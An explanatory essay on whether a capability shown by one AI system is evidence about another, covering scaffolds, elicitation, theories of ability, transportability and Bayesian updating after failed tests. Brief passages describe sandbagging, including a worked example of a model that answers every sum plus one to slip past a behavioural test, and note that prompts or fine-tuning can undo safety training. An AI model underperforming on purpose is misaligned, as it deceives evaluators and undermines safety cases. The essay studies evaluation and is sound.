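# Does showing a capability exists elsewhere establish what a particular AI system can do?

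## The inference and why it matters

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published ten research problems whose solutions they had kept off the internet. An unreleased OpenAI model wrote proofs for all ten, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) rates at least five of them as likely correct. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that public models had solved only two of the problems when the mathematicians tried them.

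People tend to shorten news like this to "AI can do research mathematics", and can then easily come to expect the same of whatever AI system they use, sell or regulate. This inference from one system to another can go wrong in two ways. People can credit a system with something that only a different system has done, or dismiss a system after a weak test when someone else has already got the result from that same system.

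### Two claims and their logic

An existence claim is that at least one system has done the task under some conditions. An attribution claim is that a named system can do the task under stated conditions. OpenAI's announcement supports an existence claim, but a mathematician deciding whether to pay for a chatbot needs evidence for an attribution claim about that chatbot. The source system is the one that showed the capability, and the target system is the one whose capability is in question.

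Let $D(s,c,T)$ mean that system $s$ does task $T$ under conditions $c$, which include such things as the number of tries and the amount of human help. The existence claim, $\exists s\,\exists c\;D(s,c,T)$, is that some system does the task under some conditions. The attribution claim, $D(a,c_0,T)$, is that one named system $a$ does it under one stated set of conditions $c_0$. The attribution claim entails the existence claim, since $a$ is itself an example, but the reverse doesn't hold. If another system $b$ does the task and $a$ never does, the existence claim is true and the attribution claim about $a$ is false. Inferring the attribution claim from the existence claim requires an extra premise about what $a$ and $b$ have in common, called a transfer condition.

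The same gap exists when a system fails a test. The failure establishes $\neg D(a,c_1,T)$, where $c_1$ is the set of conditions the tester happened to use. It does not prove the much stronger claim that the system cannot do the task, $\forall c\;\neg D(a,c,T)$, which means failure under every set of conditions.

Everyday talk about AI leaves most of these variables unstated. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes out the usual claim as a template: at some point soon, some tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and some level of quality. Tao treats each of the eight uses of "some" as a blank to fill in. Two people can agree with the general claim but disagree about how to fill in nearly all of the blanks.

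Tao also complains that the public hears about successes and not failures, and that the number of attempts often stays secret. This hardly matters for an existence claim, which one genuine success settles, but it matters a lot for an attribution claim. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had solved ten mathematical problems for less than $2,000 each. None had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems had used up $2,000 without a solution. If OpenAI tried only those ten, a solution costs at most $2,000. If it tried two hundred at the same price, a solution costs closer to $40,000, and a user with one similar problem should expect a one in twenty chance of getting it solved.

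### What a system consists of

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which can differ a good deal in ability. In the February case, "the OpenAI model" was several sets of weights, because the internal model was still in training when the problems came out, as the researcher James R. Lee recalled in OpenAI's account. It could already solve two of the problems. After further training it could solve problem 6, and two days later it could also solve problem 4.

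Hardly anyone uses a model without a scaffold (also called a harness), which is code that prompts the model, gives it tools such as web search, and checks or combines its outputs. A good scaffold can make a real difference. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *First Proof Second Batch* that academic teams could build scaffolds that did better mathematics than the models inside them did alone, at a substantial cost.

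Much of that cost is computation. A system's computing budget is the amount of computation it may use on a task, including how long the model may reason, how many times it may retry and how many tool calls it may make. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) describes a system by how much computation it uses, how it allocates that computation and what information it can access, and expresses the quality of its work as a function of all three. Access to information is easy to overlook, but letting a system see an answer key adds almost no computation and greatly changes what its score means.

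A test therefore measures the whole package of weights, scaffold, tools, budget and settings, and "system" here means that package. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines capabilities as what something can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) asks evaluators to specify both the identity of the test subject and its operating context. Identity covers the architecture, parameters, version and any fine-tuning (further training on additional data). Operating context includes the settings, the tools, the budget and how the tester accessed the model. A product name rarely specifies all of these details.

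Most capability figures come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. A benchmark's format alone can change the score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), models scored 9 percentage points higher on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, when they picked from multiple-choice options than when they had to write out an answer. On resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, they scored 20 points lower with multiple choice. Someone who had seen the scores from only one format could not have guessed the size of the difference.

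Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, computing budget or further training. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that poor elicitation can lead them to misjudge a model badly. The usual mistake is to underestimate the model, though a tester can also tune the prompts so closely to one test that the score is a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model showed on a test and what it would show with better elicitation.

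### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

A system that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound and treat it as conclusive. That seems right for the task itself, but less so for the broader skill the task is taken to represent. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that test questions leak into training data, and that any task precise enough to make a benchmark can also be trained for, so a high score need not reflect the general skill. They add that a single success may show that a task is feasible but give little evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

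A system's failure at a task does not set an upper bound on what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on a software security benchmark. It first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, a common kind of memory error. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them given several attempts. The 5% result reflected the limit of the earlier set-up rather than the limit of the model.

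Some failures have more mundane causes. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, may get stuck on a CAPTCHA or hit a limit on how often it can query a website. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Careful experimenters allow for this when they report a poor result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gave its agents 20 to 40 model calls per task and presents the scores as a bound on what minimal scaffolds achieve. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) gave the public models one attempt at each problem and expected that some back-and-forth would produce better answers. OpenAI's staff, working with an internal model, sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. This difference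 in effort may explain some of the gap between the internal model and the public ones.

Repeated failures still give some evidence about a system's success rate. Suppose a system fails thirty independent attempts under the same conditions. A system with a 10% success rate would do that only about 4% of the time, so the true rate in those conditions is probably lower than 10%. This result applies only to the scaffold and budget tested, and an untried scaffold could have a different success rate. Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception when the question is whether people could misuse a model, because evaluators then need only be better at elicitation than the likely attackers. They doubt that current evaluations meet even that standard.

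### Four kinds of "elsewhere"

How far a result can travel depends partly on how much the source and the target share.

The two systems share most when they use the same weights and only the user differs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and thousands of companies may rent access to the same closed one. The differences between two users are then in the scaffold, tools, budget and settings, all of which the second user can in principle copy. In practice, the first user may have kept the scaffold private or spent more than the second can afford. The GPT-4 Turbo result is one such case.

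The link is looser when the two systems are different versions with the same name. A laboratory may announce a result from one checkpoint and release another, or sell free and paid tiers under one brand. A later Astra customer cannot tell from OpenAI's phrase "an internal version of Astra" whether the product contains the weights that solved the ten problems, and may overlook the question because the name is the same.

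The capability may also have been shown in another model from the same laboratory. The two models may share training data and methods, but their weights differ and often their sizes do too, as with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. Anyone using GPT-5.2 Pro, one of the public models that the mathematicians had tried, was in this position in February 2026. OpenAI said it was excited to bring the new capabilities to future public models, but that plan was not evidence about GPT-5.2 Pro.

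The most distant case is a model from a different laboratory. For a user of Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, the other public model in those trials, OpenAI's result showed that some current system could solve the problems. The two companies' models may well have similar architectures and have learned from similar public text, but outsiders can rarely check how similar they are.

This order is based on what two systems share and does not predict which will perform better. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showing that changing the elicitation affected results on certain agent tasks much more than changing the model version did. A system with the same weights but a poor scaffold can do worse than a rival's model in a good one.

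### Two errors and who pays for them

Over-attribution means crediting a target system with a capability that only some other system has shown, while under-attribution means denying it a capability that other people have already elicited from it.

Academic papers can spread under-attribution to the public. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, and estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem step by step before answering, only 21.2% disclose whether that mode was on. In a hypothetical example they give, a study tests GPT-4o mini without tools or reasoning and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and a clinician reasonably gives up on systems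 that the study did not test.

The tested models also tend to be outdated. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the median paper's model scored 10.45 points below the best model available at the time. That figure relies on estimated test dates, and among the 746 scored papers that give a date, the median gap is 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so their audit shows how easily a reader could underrate current systems, but not how many of the conclusions are wrong.

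Buyers lose money mostly through over-attribution, when they assume a product can do what was demonstrated elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The experiment cost about $20,000 and took weeks of agent time and a good deal of scaffolding. A firm that buys an ordinary subscription because of that demonstration doesn't get the same budget, agent time or scaffolding. A firm that makes the opposite mistake and passes up a tool that would have worked probably never finds out.

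For a safety evaluator, under-attribution is the more dangerous error. Developers defend the release of a model with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. According to Barnett and Thiergart, these arguments often rest on the premise that a model which shows no dangerous capability in tests probably cannot do harm with it. If the tests did not bring out the model's full capabilities, the premise fails, and an attacker with a better scaffold may be the one to discover what the tests missed. Over-attribution is also a problem, mainly because it wastes time and safeguards on a model that did not need them.

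Both errors matter to regulators. If the rules assume that every model can do what the strongest one has done, small developers pay for uninformative tests. If the rules accept a poor score as proof of harmlessness, a dangerous model can pass. Forecasters who treat a capability's first demonstration as its arrival in everyday products will date it too early, and those who treat published studies of older models as the state of the art will date it too late.

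Some people need to know only that some AI system has a capability. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable human intervention, and the computation for development cost $25. They told Apple four weeks before the public because agents may soon be able to submit apps in bulk. An app store has to handle submissions from any agent, so it mattered little to Apple which model had built and published this one.

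## What theory says about capability and transfer

Whether a finding about one AI system holds for another depends partly on what it means for a system to be one that "can" do a task. In the weakest sense, it means that some network could do the task with the right weights. In a much stronger sense, it means that this particular system will do the task reliably when asked. Philosophers have long argued over such senses of ability, and statisticians have worked out when a result from one population holds in another.

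### Weights that exist and weights that a model has

Current AI models are neural networks, and the weights of a neural network determine which function of its input it computes. Mathematicians have proved that some setting of the weights exists for a very wide range of functions. The best known result is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved in 1989. It covers networks with a single middle layer of simple units of a suitable kind. Take any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded set of inputs $K$, and any margin of error $\varepsilon > 0$. Then there are a number of units $N$ and a setting of the weights $\theta$ such that

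$$|g_{N,\theta}(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in K,$$

where $g_{N,\theta}$ is the function that the network computes.

The theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist, so it does not show that a particular large model can compute a given function, just as the existence of one system with a capability does not show that another system has it. A released model has one particular $N$ and one particular $\theta$, and the theorem gives no reason to think that they are the right ones. A difficult function may also require an $N$ far larger than that of any network anyone could build.

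Training may also fail to find weights that exist. Suppose that the input is a string of a hundred zeros and ones, and that the task is to report whether there is an odd number of ones in fifty secret positions. Someone who knows the positions can write down suitable weights by hand. They give those fifty positions a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, so that the network receives the count $s$ of ones that matter. Fifty simple units can then compute

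$$s - 2\max(0, s-1) + 2\max(0, s-2) - 2\max(0, s-3) + \dots,$$

which equals 1 when $s$ is odd and 0 when it is even. Developers usually train networks by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on a set of examples. For this task the direction is almost the same whichever fifty positions are the secret ones, so the network learns next to nothing about them. An ordinary method for solving simultaneous equations finds the positions from a few hundred examples. The problem is therefore with this way of training rather than with the task.

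Existence theorems refute the claim that no neural network could ever do a task, but they don't show whether a particular trained model can do it.

### What it takes for a model to be able

Even for a fixed program, the mere possibility of an output is too weak a test of capability. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, with every token equally likely. UNIFORM could produce any text that a real language model produces, including a correct proof of a hard theorem, but it would be silly to say that UNIFORM can prove theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) makes a similar point with a die. A person who rolls a six was able to roll one in a simple sense, but lacked the control that a more demanding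 kind of ability requires.

According to Harding and Sharadin, people who work with AI mostly assume a definition that avoids this problem: a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it does X reliably across a range of suitable questions. These conditions include the prompt, the method for choosing each word from the model's probabilities, and the rest of the scaffold. The definition rules out UNIFORM but allows for a capable model to fail in poor conditions, much as an antiques expert in a dark room may fail to spot a forged vase.

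But it still counts reliable success for the wrong reason. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Researchers found that simple shortcuts explained much of its success, such as accepting any conclusion that reused enough of the premises' words. When they wrote examples in which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT did much worse. GPT-4 had largely memorised a public collection of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers used to test causal reasoning. If a source system succeeds in either way, its success is a poor guide even to its own performance on new questions.

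Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition about trying. On their conditional analysis, a model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions under which, across suitable questions, it reliably does X if it tries to. A model "tries" to do X, in their sense, when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. This does not assume that the model has intentions or a will.

One proposed behavioural test for trying is whether the output changes when a detail that matters to the task changes, and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If the user replaces 23 with 24, a model that is trying to add should give a different answer. If the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead, the answer should still be 57. Now suppose the prompt begins with an instruction to answer 57 whatever the question is. The model gives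 the right answer to 23 + 34, but it also gives 57 for 24 + 34, so its first answer is no evidence that it can add.

An evaluator who follows this account collects many outputs, discards those in which the model did not try, and counts the successes among the rest. The evaluator repeats this under several sets of conditions, looking for one in which the model succeeds reliably. Harding and Sharadin warn that the result means less when the model tried to answer only a few of the questions. The search can never cover every possible set of conditions, so a conclusion that the model cannot do the task depends on how good the search was.

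The behavioural test can miss sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Suppose a model works out every sum correctly and then adds one. It answers 58 to 23 + 34, however the question is worded, and 59 when 23 becomes 24. It passes both parts of the test, so the evaluator counts it as trying to add and failing. The full definition does better here, because "adding and then going one higher" explains the answers better than "adding" does, but the evaluator has to think of that explanation first. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour can fail to show which explanation is right and that evaluators may have to examine a model's internal workings.

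### What the account implies about other models

Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and weights, and treat nearly everything else as background conditions. Their definition of a capability requires only that some suitable set of conditions exist, so anyone's success with the same weights can count as evidence of the capability. For example, researchers used a new scaffold to get GPT-4 Turbo to exploit memory errors. Under this definition, their result also applied to the model every other customer was using, provided that the success was reliable and not a coincidence.

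A customer usually wants to know what the model can do in the customer's own set-up. Harding and Sharadin call this a deployment-specific ability, and they assess it by holding fixed whatever the user cannot change. A model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce harmful text but lacks the deployment-specific one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She still has the general ability to serve, but she is in no position to serve now. A claim that a target system has a capability is about specific ability, because it concerns the whole system and not just the model.

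Harding and Sharadin's account supports no inference from one model to another with different weights, because the conditional may be true of one and false of the other. Fine-tuning also produces a different model on this view, but they allow an indirect inference that if a small amount of further training is enough to make a model do X, the original model probably already had the ability.

They also treat an especially complex scaffold, such as one that chains many model calls together, as creating a new model. This makes some attributions a matter of convention. When an academic team's scaffold produces better mathematics than the model inside it does alone, one person may credit the model and another the combination, even though they agree about what happened. The two people can avoid the argument by saying which system did the work.

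One objection to the conditional analysis comes from safety training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly makes a model less likely to try harmful things and leaves its ability to do them intact, since clever prompts get around the training and a little fine-tuning can undo it. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try to write hate speech. It would be natural to say the model had lost the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case the conditional analysis wrongly implies that it still has the ability.

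Harding and Sharadin reply that they are unsure whether that conditional has a definite truth value, because they mean so little by "trying". In case it does, they offer an amendment from the philosophy of human ability. Under it, a model can do X only if some action is practically available to it and, if it tried that action, it would typically do X. For a model that produces text, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it. The perfectly trained model has no such action available, so it lacks the ability.

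The amendment handles the imagined case, but real language models normally give every possible text a nonzero probability, as does UNIFORM, so someone has to decide how likely an action must be before it counts as available. The philosophers Kearl and Wallace raise a deeper objection. They argue that the best recent conditional theories assume an ability to perform basic actions, which is part of what such theories should explain, and they doubt that any conditional theory will succeed. But they accept that a theory may assume this ability if it is meant only to sort true ability claims from false ones. That is all an evaluator needs, so their objection matters less here than in metaphysics.

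The same evidence can lead to a different conclusion under other definitions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when the model's average score across a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. Suppose a model succeeds with only one of ten prompts, but always with that one. Harding and Sharadin would say that it has the capability. Its average score is only 10%, so *The Master Key Hypothesis* would at most call the capability latent, meaning that prompting or an intervention on the model's internal state can bring it out without training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability of a correct answer. Below a tiny $\varepsilon$, success is practically impossible; above $\delta$, the model solves the task reliably; in between, its successes may be lucky guesses.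 People who disagree about whether another user's success shows what "the model can do" may be using different definitions.

### What a score measures

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators need a theory of what it means to be capable at a task before they can treat a benchmark score as evidence of that capability. Evaluators usually leave that theory unstated.

The usual theory is the simplest one. Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, treats an observed score $\phi$ as a true score $\theta$ plus random error $\epsilon$:

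$$\phi = \theta + \epsilon.$$

Every question counts equally, and capability is average performance. Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams, instead takes ability to be a hidden quantity that makes correct answers more likely. In its one-dimensional form, the chance of answering question $i$ correctly is

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sigma(a_i\theta - b_i),$$

where $b_i$ is the difficulty of the question, $a_i$ is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two models with the same share of correct answers can then have different abilities, because one of them got the more telling questions right.

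Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the same results, from seven open-weight models on eight language and reasoning tasks. The first measures capability by accuracy, and the second also accounts for question difficulty, so a Qwen model with the same accuracy on two tasks had a higher ability estimate on the one with harder questions. The other two theories divide capability into separate skills. Their estimates were similar for most skills, but one theory gave the models markedly higher scores for social reasoning. That theory also included a skill called world knowledge, which could account for wrong answers about films and about causes. Both analyses used the same answers and differed only in the skills they assumed.

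A skills theory also shows why a single result may be weak evidence of what a model can do. In an invented example, a question requires two skills. A model with both answers correctly 90% of the time, and a model lacking at least one guesses correctly 20% of the time. A correct answer is then only 4.5 times as likely from the first model as from the second, and the first model still gets one such question in ten wrong. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise does not treat a single failed question as a capability failure, since ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer could explain it.

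Jo and Wilson add that these theories of human ability all assume errors are random, and that AI models break this assumption. A model's answers shift in consistent ways with the phrasing, the settings and the earlier conversation. A benchmark normally has one phrasing of each question, often written by the same few people, so adding more questions in the same style does not average out the shift. They recommend that evaluators test several phrasings and state which sources of variation they averaged over and which they held fixed.

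Jo and Wilson accept that developers can use a benchmark as a quick tool for improving a product without a theory, but point out that scores get reused outside their original setting. Using the score of one system (the source) to judge another (the target) is a clear case of this. If capability means average accuracy, the score describes the source's average on those questions, and applying it to the target requires a further reason. A skills theory could supply one. If the task requires certain skills, and separate tests show that the target has them, the source's success becomes relevant. But the prediction is only as good as the list of skills. Jo and Wilson agree with critics that performance in real use is the final test, and a buyer who can try the target on the actual work may not need the theory.

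### Carrying a result across populations

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they run a trial in one city and want to know what the treatment would do in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the literature mostly lists threats, or ways a result might fail to carry over, and seldom states the assumptions under which it would. They suggest that researchers do this because citing a threat makes them look prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

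In the main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. The diagram has three circles, for age ($Z$), treatment ($X$) and outcome ($Y$). Arrows run from age to treatment, because older people seek treatment more often, and from both age and treatment to outcome. A square marked $S$ stands for the differences between the two cities, and its only arrow points to age.

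The most important thing in the diagram is an arrow that is missing. Nothing runs from $S$ to the outcome, which means that people of the same age are assumed to respond alike in both cities. Given this assumption, the researchers can take the effects that they measured in Los Angeles and reweight them by New York's ages:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

The star marks New York. $do(x)$ means the researchers assigned the treatment rather than observing people who chose it. On the right-hand side, the first factor comes from the Los Angeles trial, and the second is the share of New Yorkers in each age group.

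For AI, let $X$ be the use of a certain scaffold, $Y$ success, and $Z$ task difficulty. Suppose that a model with that scaffold solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones (again, the figures are invented). A firm whose tasks are 80% easy sees a success rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. A second firm uses the same model and scaffold, but 80% of its tasks are hard, so it should expect 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42%. The second firm can work this out without running the model, provided that it knows its own mix of tasks and that tasks of the same difficulty are alike in both firms.

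If the second firm uses a different model, the calculation is no longer valid. The weights help determine whether a task and a scaffold lead to success, so the diagram needs an arrow from $S$ to $Y$. More data about the first model does not remove that arrow. If every part of the process may differ, Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that nothing carries over and that researchers have to study the target from scratch. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that decides, for any diagram of this kind, whether an effect carries over, and supplies the formula if it does. The procedure takes the diagram as given, so its user must already know where the arrows belong.

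Pearl and Bareinboim also warn against matching on a proxy for the variable that matters. Suppose the researchers record language skill instead of age, and skill affects neither the treatment nor the outcome but tends to vary with age. If New Yorkers learn the language earlier in life, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skill may differ greatly in age, and so may respond differently to the treatment. Benchmark scores can mislead in the same way. If one model has memorised many of the answers and another has worked them out, they may get the same score but will perform differently on new problems. This is a problem for any rule that relies on comparing models, including the EU provision that lets developers reduce testing of a new model by comparing it with an accepted one.

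### The extrapolator's circle

People have to know how the target works to fill in such a diagram, but they usually turn to a source because they cannot study the target well enough. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*, a book Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. To justify using the source, a researcher must show that it resembles the target in the respects that matter. If showing that requires knowing how the target behaves, the researcher no longer needs the source.

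If we assume that a finding carries over unless we know of a reason it wouldn't, inference becomes easiest where we know least, as Trott points out, following Steel. Outsiders know so little about closed models that they can truthfully say they know of no relevant difference between two of them, but this shouldn't reassure anyone that a finding about one applies to the other.

Steel's solution is to break the process into stages and compare the source and target at the stages where they are most likely to differ. The main example is aflatoxins, poisons that certain moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but experiments did not find that they do so in mice, and testing them on people would be unethical. Researchers compared how the three species break the poison down and found that the first phase was similar in all of them. In the second phase, mice neutralised the poison very effectively,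 while rats and humans did not. Later stages, including a characteristic kind of DNA damage, also appeared in both rats and human cells. The researchers concluded that the rat was the better guide to humans, without observing the whole process in a person. Trott notes a weakness in part of this evidence, which compares cells in living rats with human cells in a dish.

For many AI tasks the circle is easy to avoid, because anyone with access to the target can run it on the task. The circle matters when the target is unreleased, when a full attempt costs thousands of dollars, or when the task is too dangerous to attempt. Comparing the systems stage by stage can then help. For example, if a source system proved a theorem by first finding a key intermediate result, a tester could give that result to the target and ask it to derive the theorem.

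*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, applies this idea by measuring how often a model succeeds at each step of a task when it gets no help on the earlier steps, when it gets correct answers to them, and when it gets false answers to them. If the target fails to prove the theorem even when it has the correct intermediate result, then finding that result is not its only problem. If it succeeds, it can do the later stage, but the tester still does not know whether it could have found the intermediate result by itself.

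Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared when and where one simple component forms in different language models. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, and Trott looked for heads that attend to the token just before the current one. The models came in four sizes, with nine versions of each size that shared a design and training data but started training from different random numbers. Such heads appeared in all the sizes after about a thousand training steps, but their position inside the model varied a good deal, even among versions of one size. So a finding about when a component forms can carry over between two models even when a finding about where it sits does not. These were tiny models with the same training data, and Trott measured where the heads attend rather than what they contribute to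 the model's predictions. Two large models from rival laboratories may have much less in common.

### Five transfer conditions

A source system's success is good evidence about what the target system can do if the following conditions hold. Each condition rules out one kind of difference between the systems that could make the inference wrong.

1. Same task. The target faces the same problem, or the same mix of problems, and has to meet the same standard of success. If the mix differs and the success rate for each type of problem is known, reweighting can correct for it.
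2. Same help. The target gets as much assistance from prompts, tools, scaffold and people as the source did. Carro and colleagues distinguish tests in which a system works out the steps for itself from tests in which a person dictates them, and a success of the second kind says little about a system that has to work alone.
3. Same budget. The target may use as much computation as the source did and make as many attempts.
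4. Shared causes of success. Whatever produced the source's success is also present in the target. With identical weights this holds for the model's own contribution, but not for the contribution of a person who chose the best of several answers.
5. No known relevant difference. Someone has looked for differences that could affect the result and has not found any.

Giving the target the "same help" as the source should mean matching the kind and amount of help and the effort spent adapting it, rather than the exact wording. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions in which it does best, because a prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse. A tester who copies the source's prompt exactly may therefore underrate the target.

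The fourth condition is usually the hardest to establish when the weights differ. A shared architecture and similar training data make it more plausible, and a comparison of stages can support it. The fifth is easy to satisfy without searching, so it should count only to the extent that the search was thorough.

A target may have the capability even when several of these conditions are not met, because it could use a different method from the source's or need less help. An unmet condition makes the source's success weaker evidence about the target, but it is not evidence that the target will fail.

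### How far a failed test should lower the estimate

People often know that another system has done a task and that their own system has failed a test of it. They can use probability theory to combine this conflicting evidence. The following example and all its figures are invented.

A firm reads that a source system can reliably solve a certain kind of scheduling problem. After the news, the firm sees a 0.5 chance that its own AI system, the target, could do the same with the firm's tools and budget. It then runs a test, which the target fails. The test has a power of 0.6, meaning that a target with the capability would pass 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, it would fail because of a bad prompt, a missing tool or some other fault in the test. A target without the capability always fails.

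Imagine two hundred firms in this position. A hundred of them have capable systems, and forty of those fail the test. The other hundred have incapable systems, and all of those fail. So 40 of the 140 failures come from capable systems, and the firm should now put the chance at 40/140, or about 0.29. Writing $C$ for "the target is capable" and $F$ for "the target fails the test", the calculation is

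$$P(C \mid F) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.29.$$

With a power of 0.95, only five of the hundred capable systems fail, so the chance that the target is capable despite failing falls to 5/105, or about 0.05. That is low enough to nearly rule out the capability, whereas the same failure on the weaker test leaves a chance of more than one in four.

If incapable systems sometimes pass by luck, the conclusion from a failure changes little, but a pass is no longer conclusive. If one in twenty passed this way, the chance that a system has the capability would be about 0.30 after failing the weaker test and about 0.92 after passing it.

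The starting figure of 0.5 already includes the news. Suppose the firm had put the chance at 0.2 beforehand. Moving to 0.5 means it considers the news four times as likely if its own system is capable as if it is not. The strength of this evidence should depend on how many of the transfer conditions hold, which varies with the kind of "elsewhere". The starting figures below are for a firm that knows nothing else about the two systems.

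| Where the success happened | Starting chance | After failing a test of power 0.6 | After failing a test of power 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, another user | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Another version with the same name | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Another model from the same laboratory | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| A model from another laboratory | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

A firm with the same weights as the source should still think its system is probably capable after failing the weaker test, and it has good reason to look for the other user's scaffold. If the success came from another laboratory's model, failing even the weaker test leaves only about a one in eleven chance that the firm's system is capable. The order of the rows can change. A firm that cannot obtain the other user's scaffold or match the budget should start well below 0.90, even with the same weights. In the last row, a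 firm should start above 0.20 if several laboratories have already reported the same success.

A second test helps only if it could detect a capability that the first one missed. Two independent tests of power 0.6 would both miss a capable system 16% of the time, so failing both would lower the probability that the system is capable from 0.5 to about 0.14. If both tests use the same inadequate scaffold, they will tend to miss the same systems, and the second failure adds very little evidence.

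In practice, the firm has to estimate the power of its test. One way is to run the test on a system known to have the capability, such as the source. If the source fails too, the test is probably at fault. If the source passes nineteen times out of twenty, the test's power is about 0.95 for the source. The power may be lower for the target, particularly if the tester wrote the prompts with the source in mind. Direct measurements of the target's elicitation gap, if available, would be a better guide.

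## Statistical studies that predict one model from others

The firm in the scheduling example based its starting estimate on where the success had happened. In practice it would also have its AI system's scores on some benchmarks, and the scores of dozens of other models on those benchmarks and many others. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on another, the firm can use its system's known scores to estimate the missing ones.

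Predicting one model's results from those of others works fairly well for ordinary benchmark scores. It is less useful for judging whether a target model can repeat what a source model has just done, because the methods start from the target's own results and the source's success alone barely changes the estimate.

### A table with gaps

Much of this work goes back to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), in which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used results from existing models instead of training new ones. They summarised each model by a few capability measures computed from a fixed set of standard benchmarks, then fitted a separate formula to predict performance on each harder task.

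Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, point out that this approach needs a nearly complete table of scores. Ruan and colleagues' table was missing under 5% of its entries. Public results for current models have many more gaps, because each developer reports different benchmarks and drops old ones as they become too easy.

In May 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled a table with a row for each of 84 models and a column for each of 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3%) contain a score. The scores come from release announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. The table includes only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores from at least eight models. Each model appears in only one setting, because a second setting would add a nearly identical row and make missing scores trivially easy to fill in.

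### How BenchPress fills a gap

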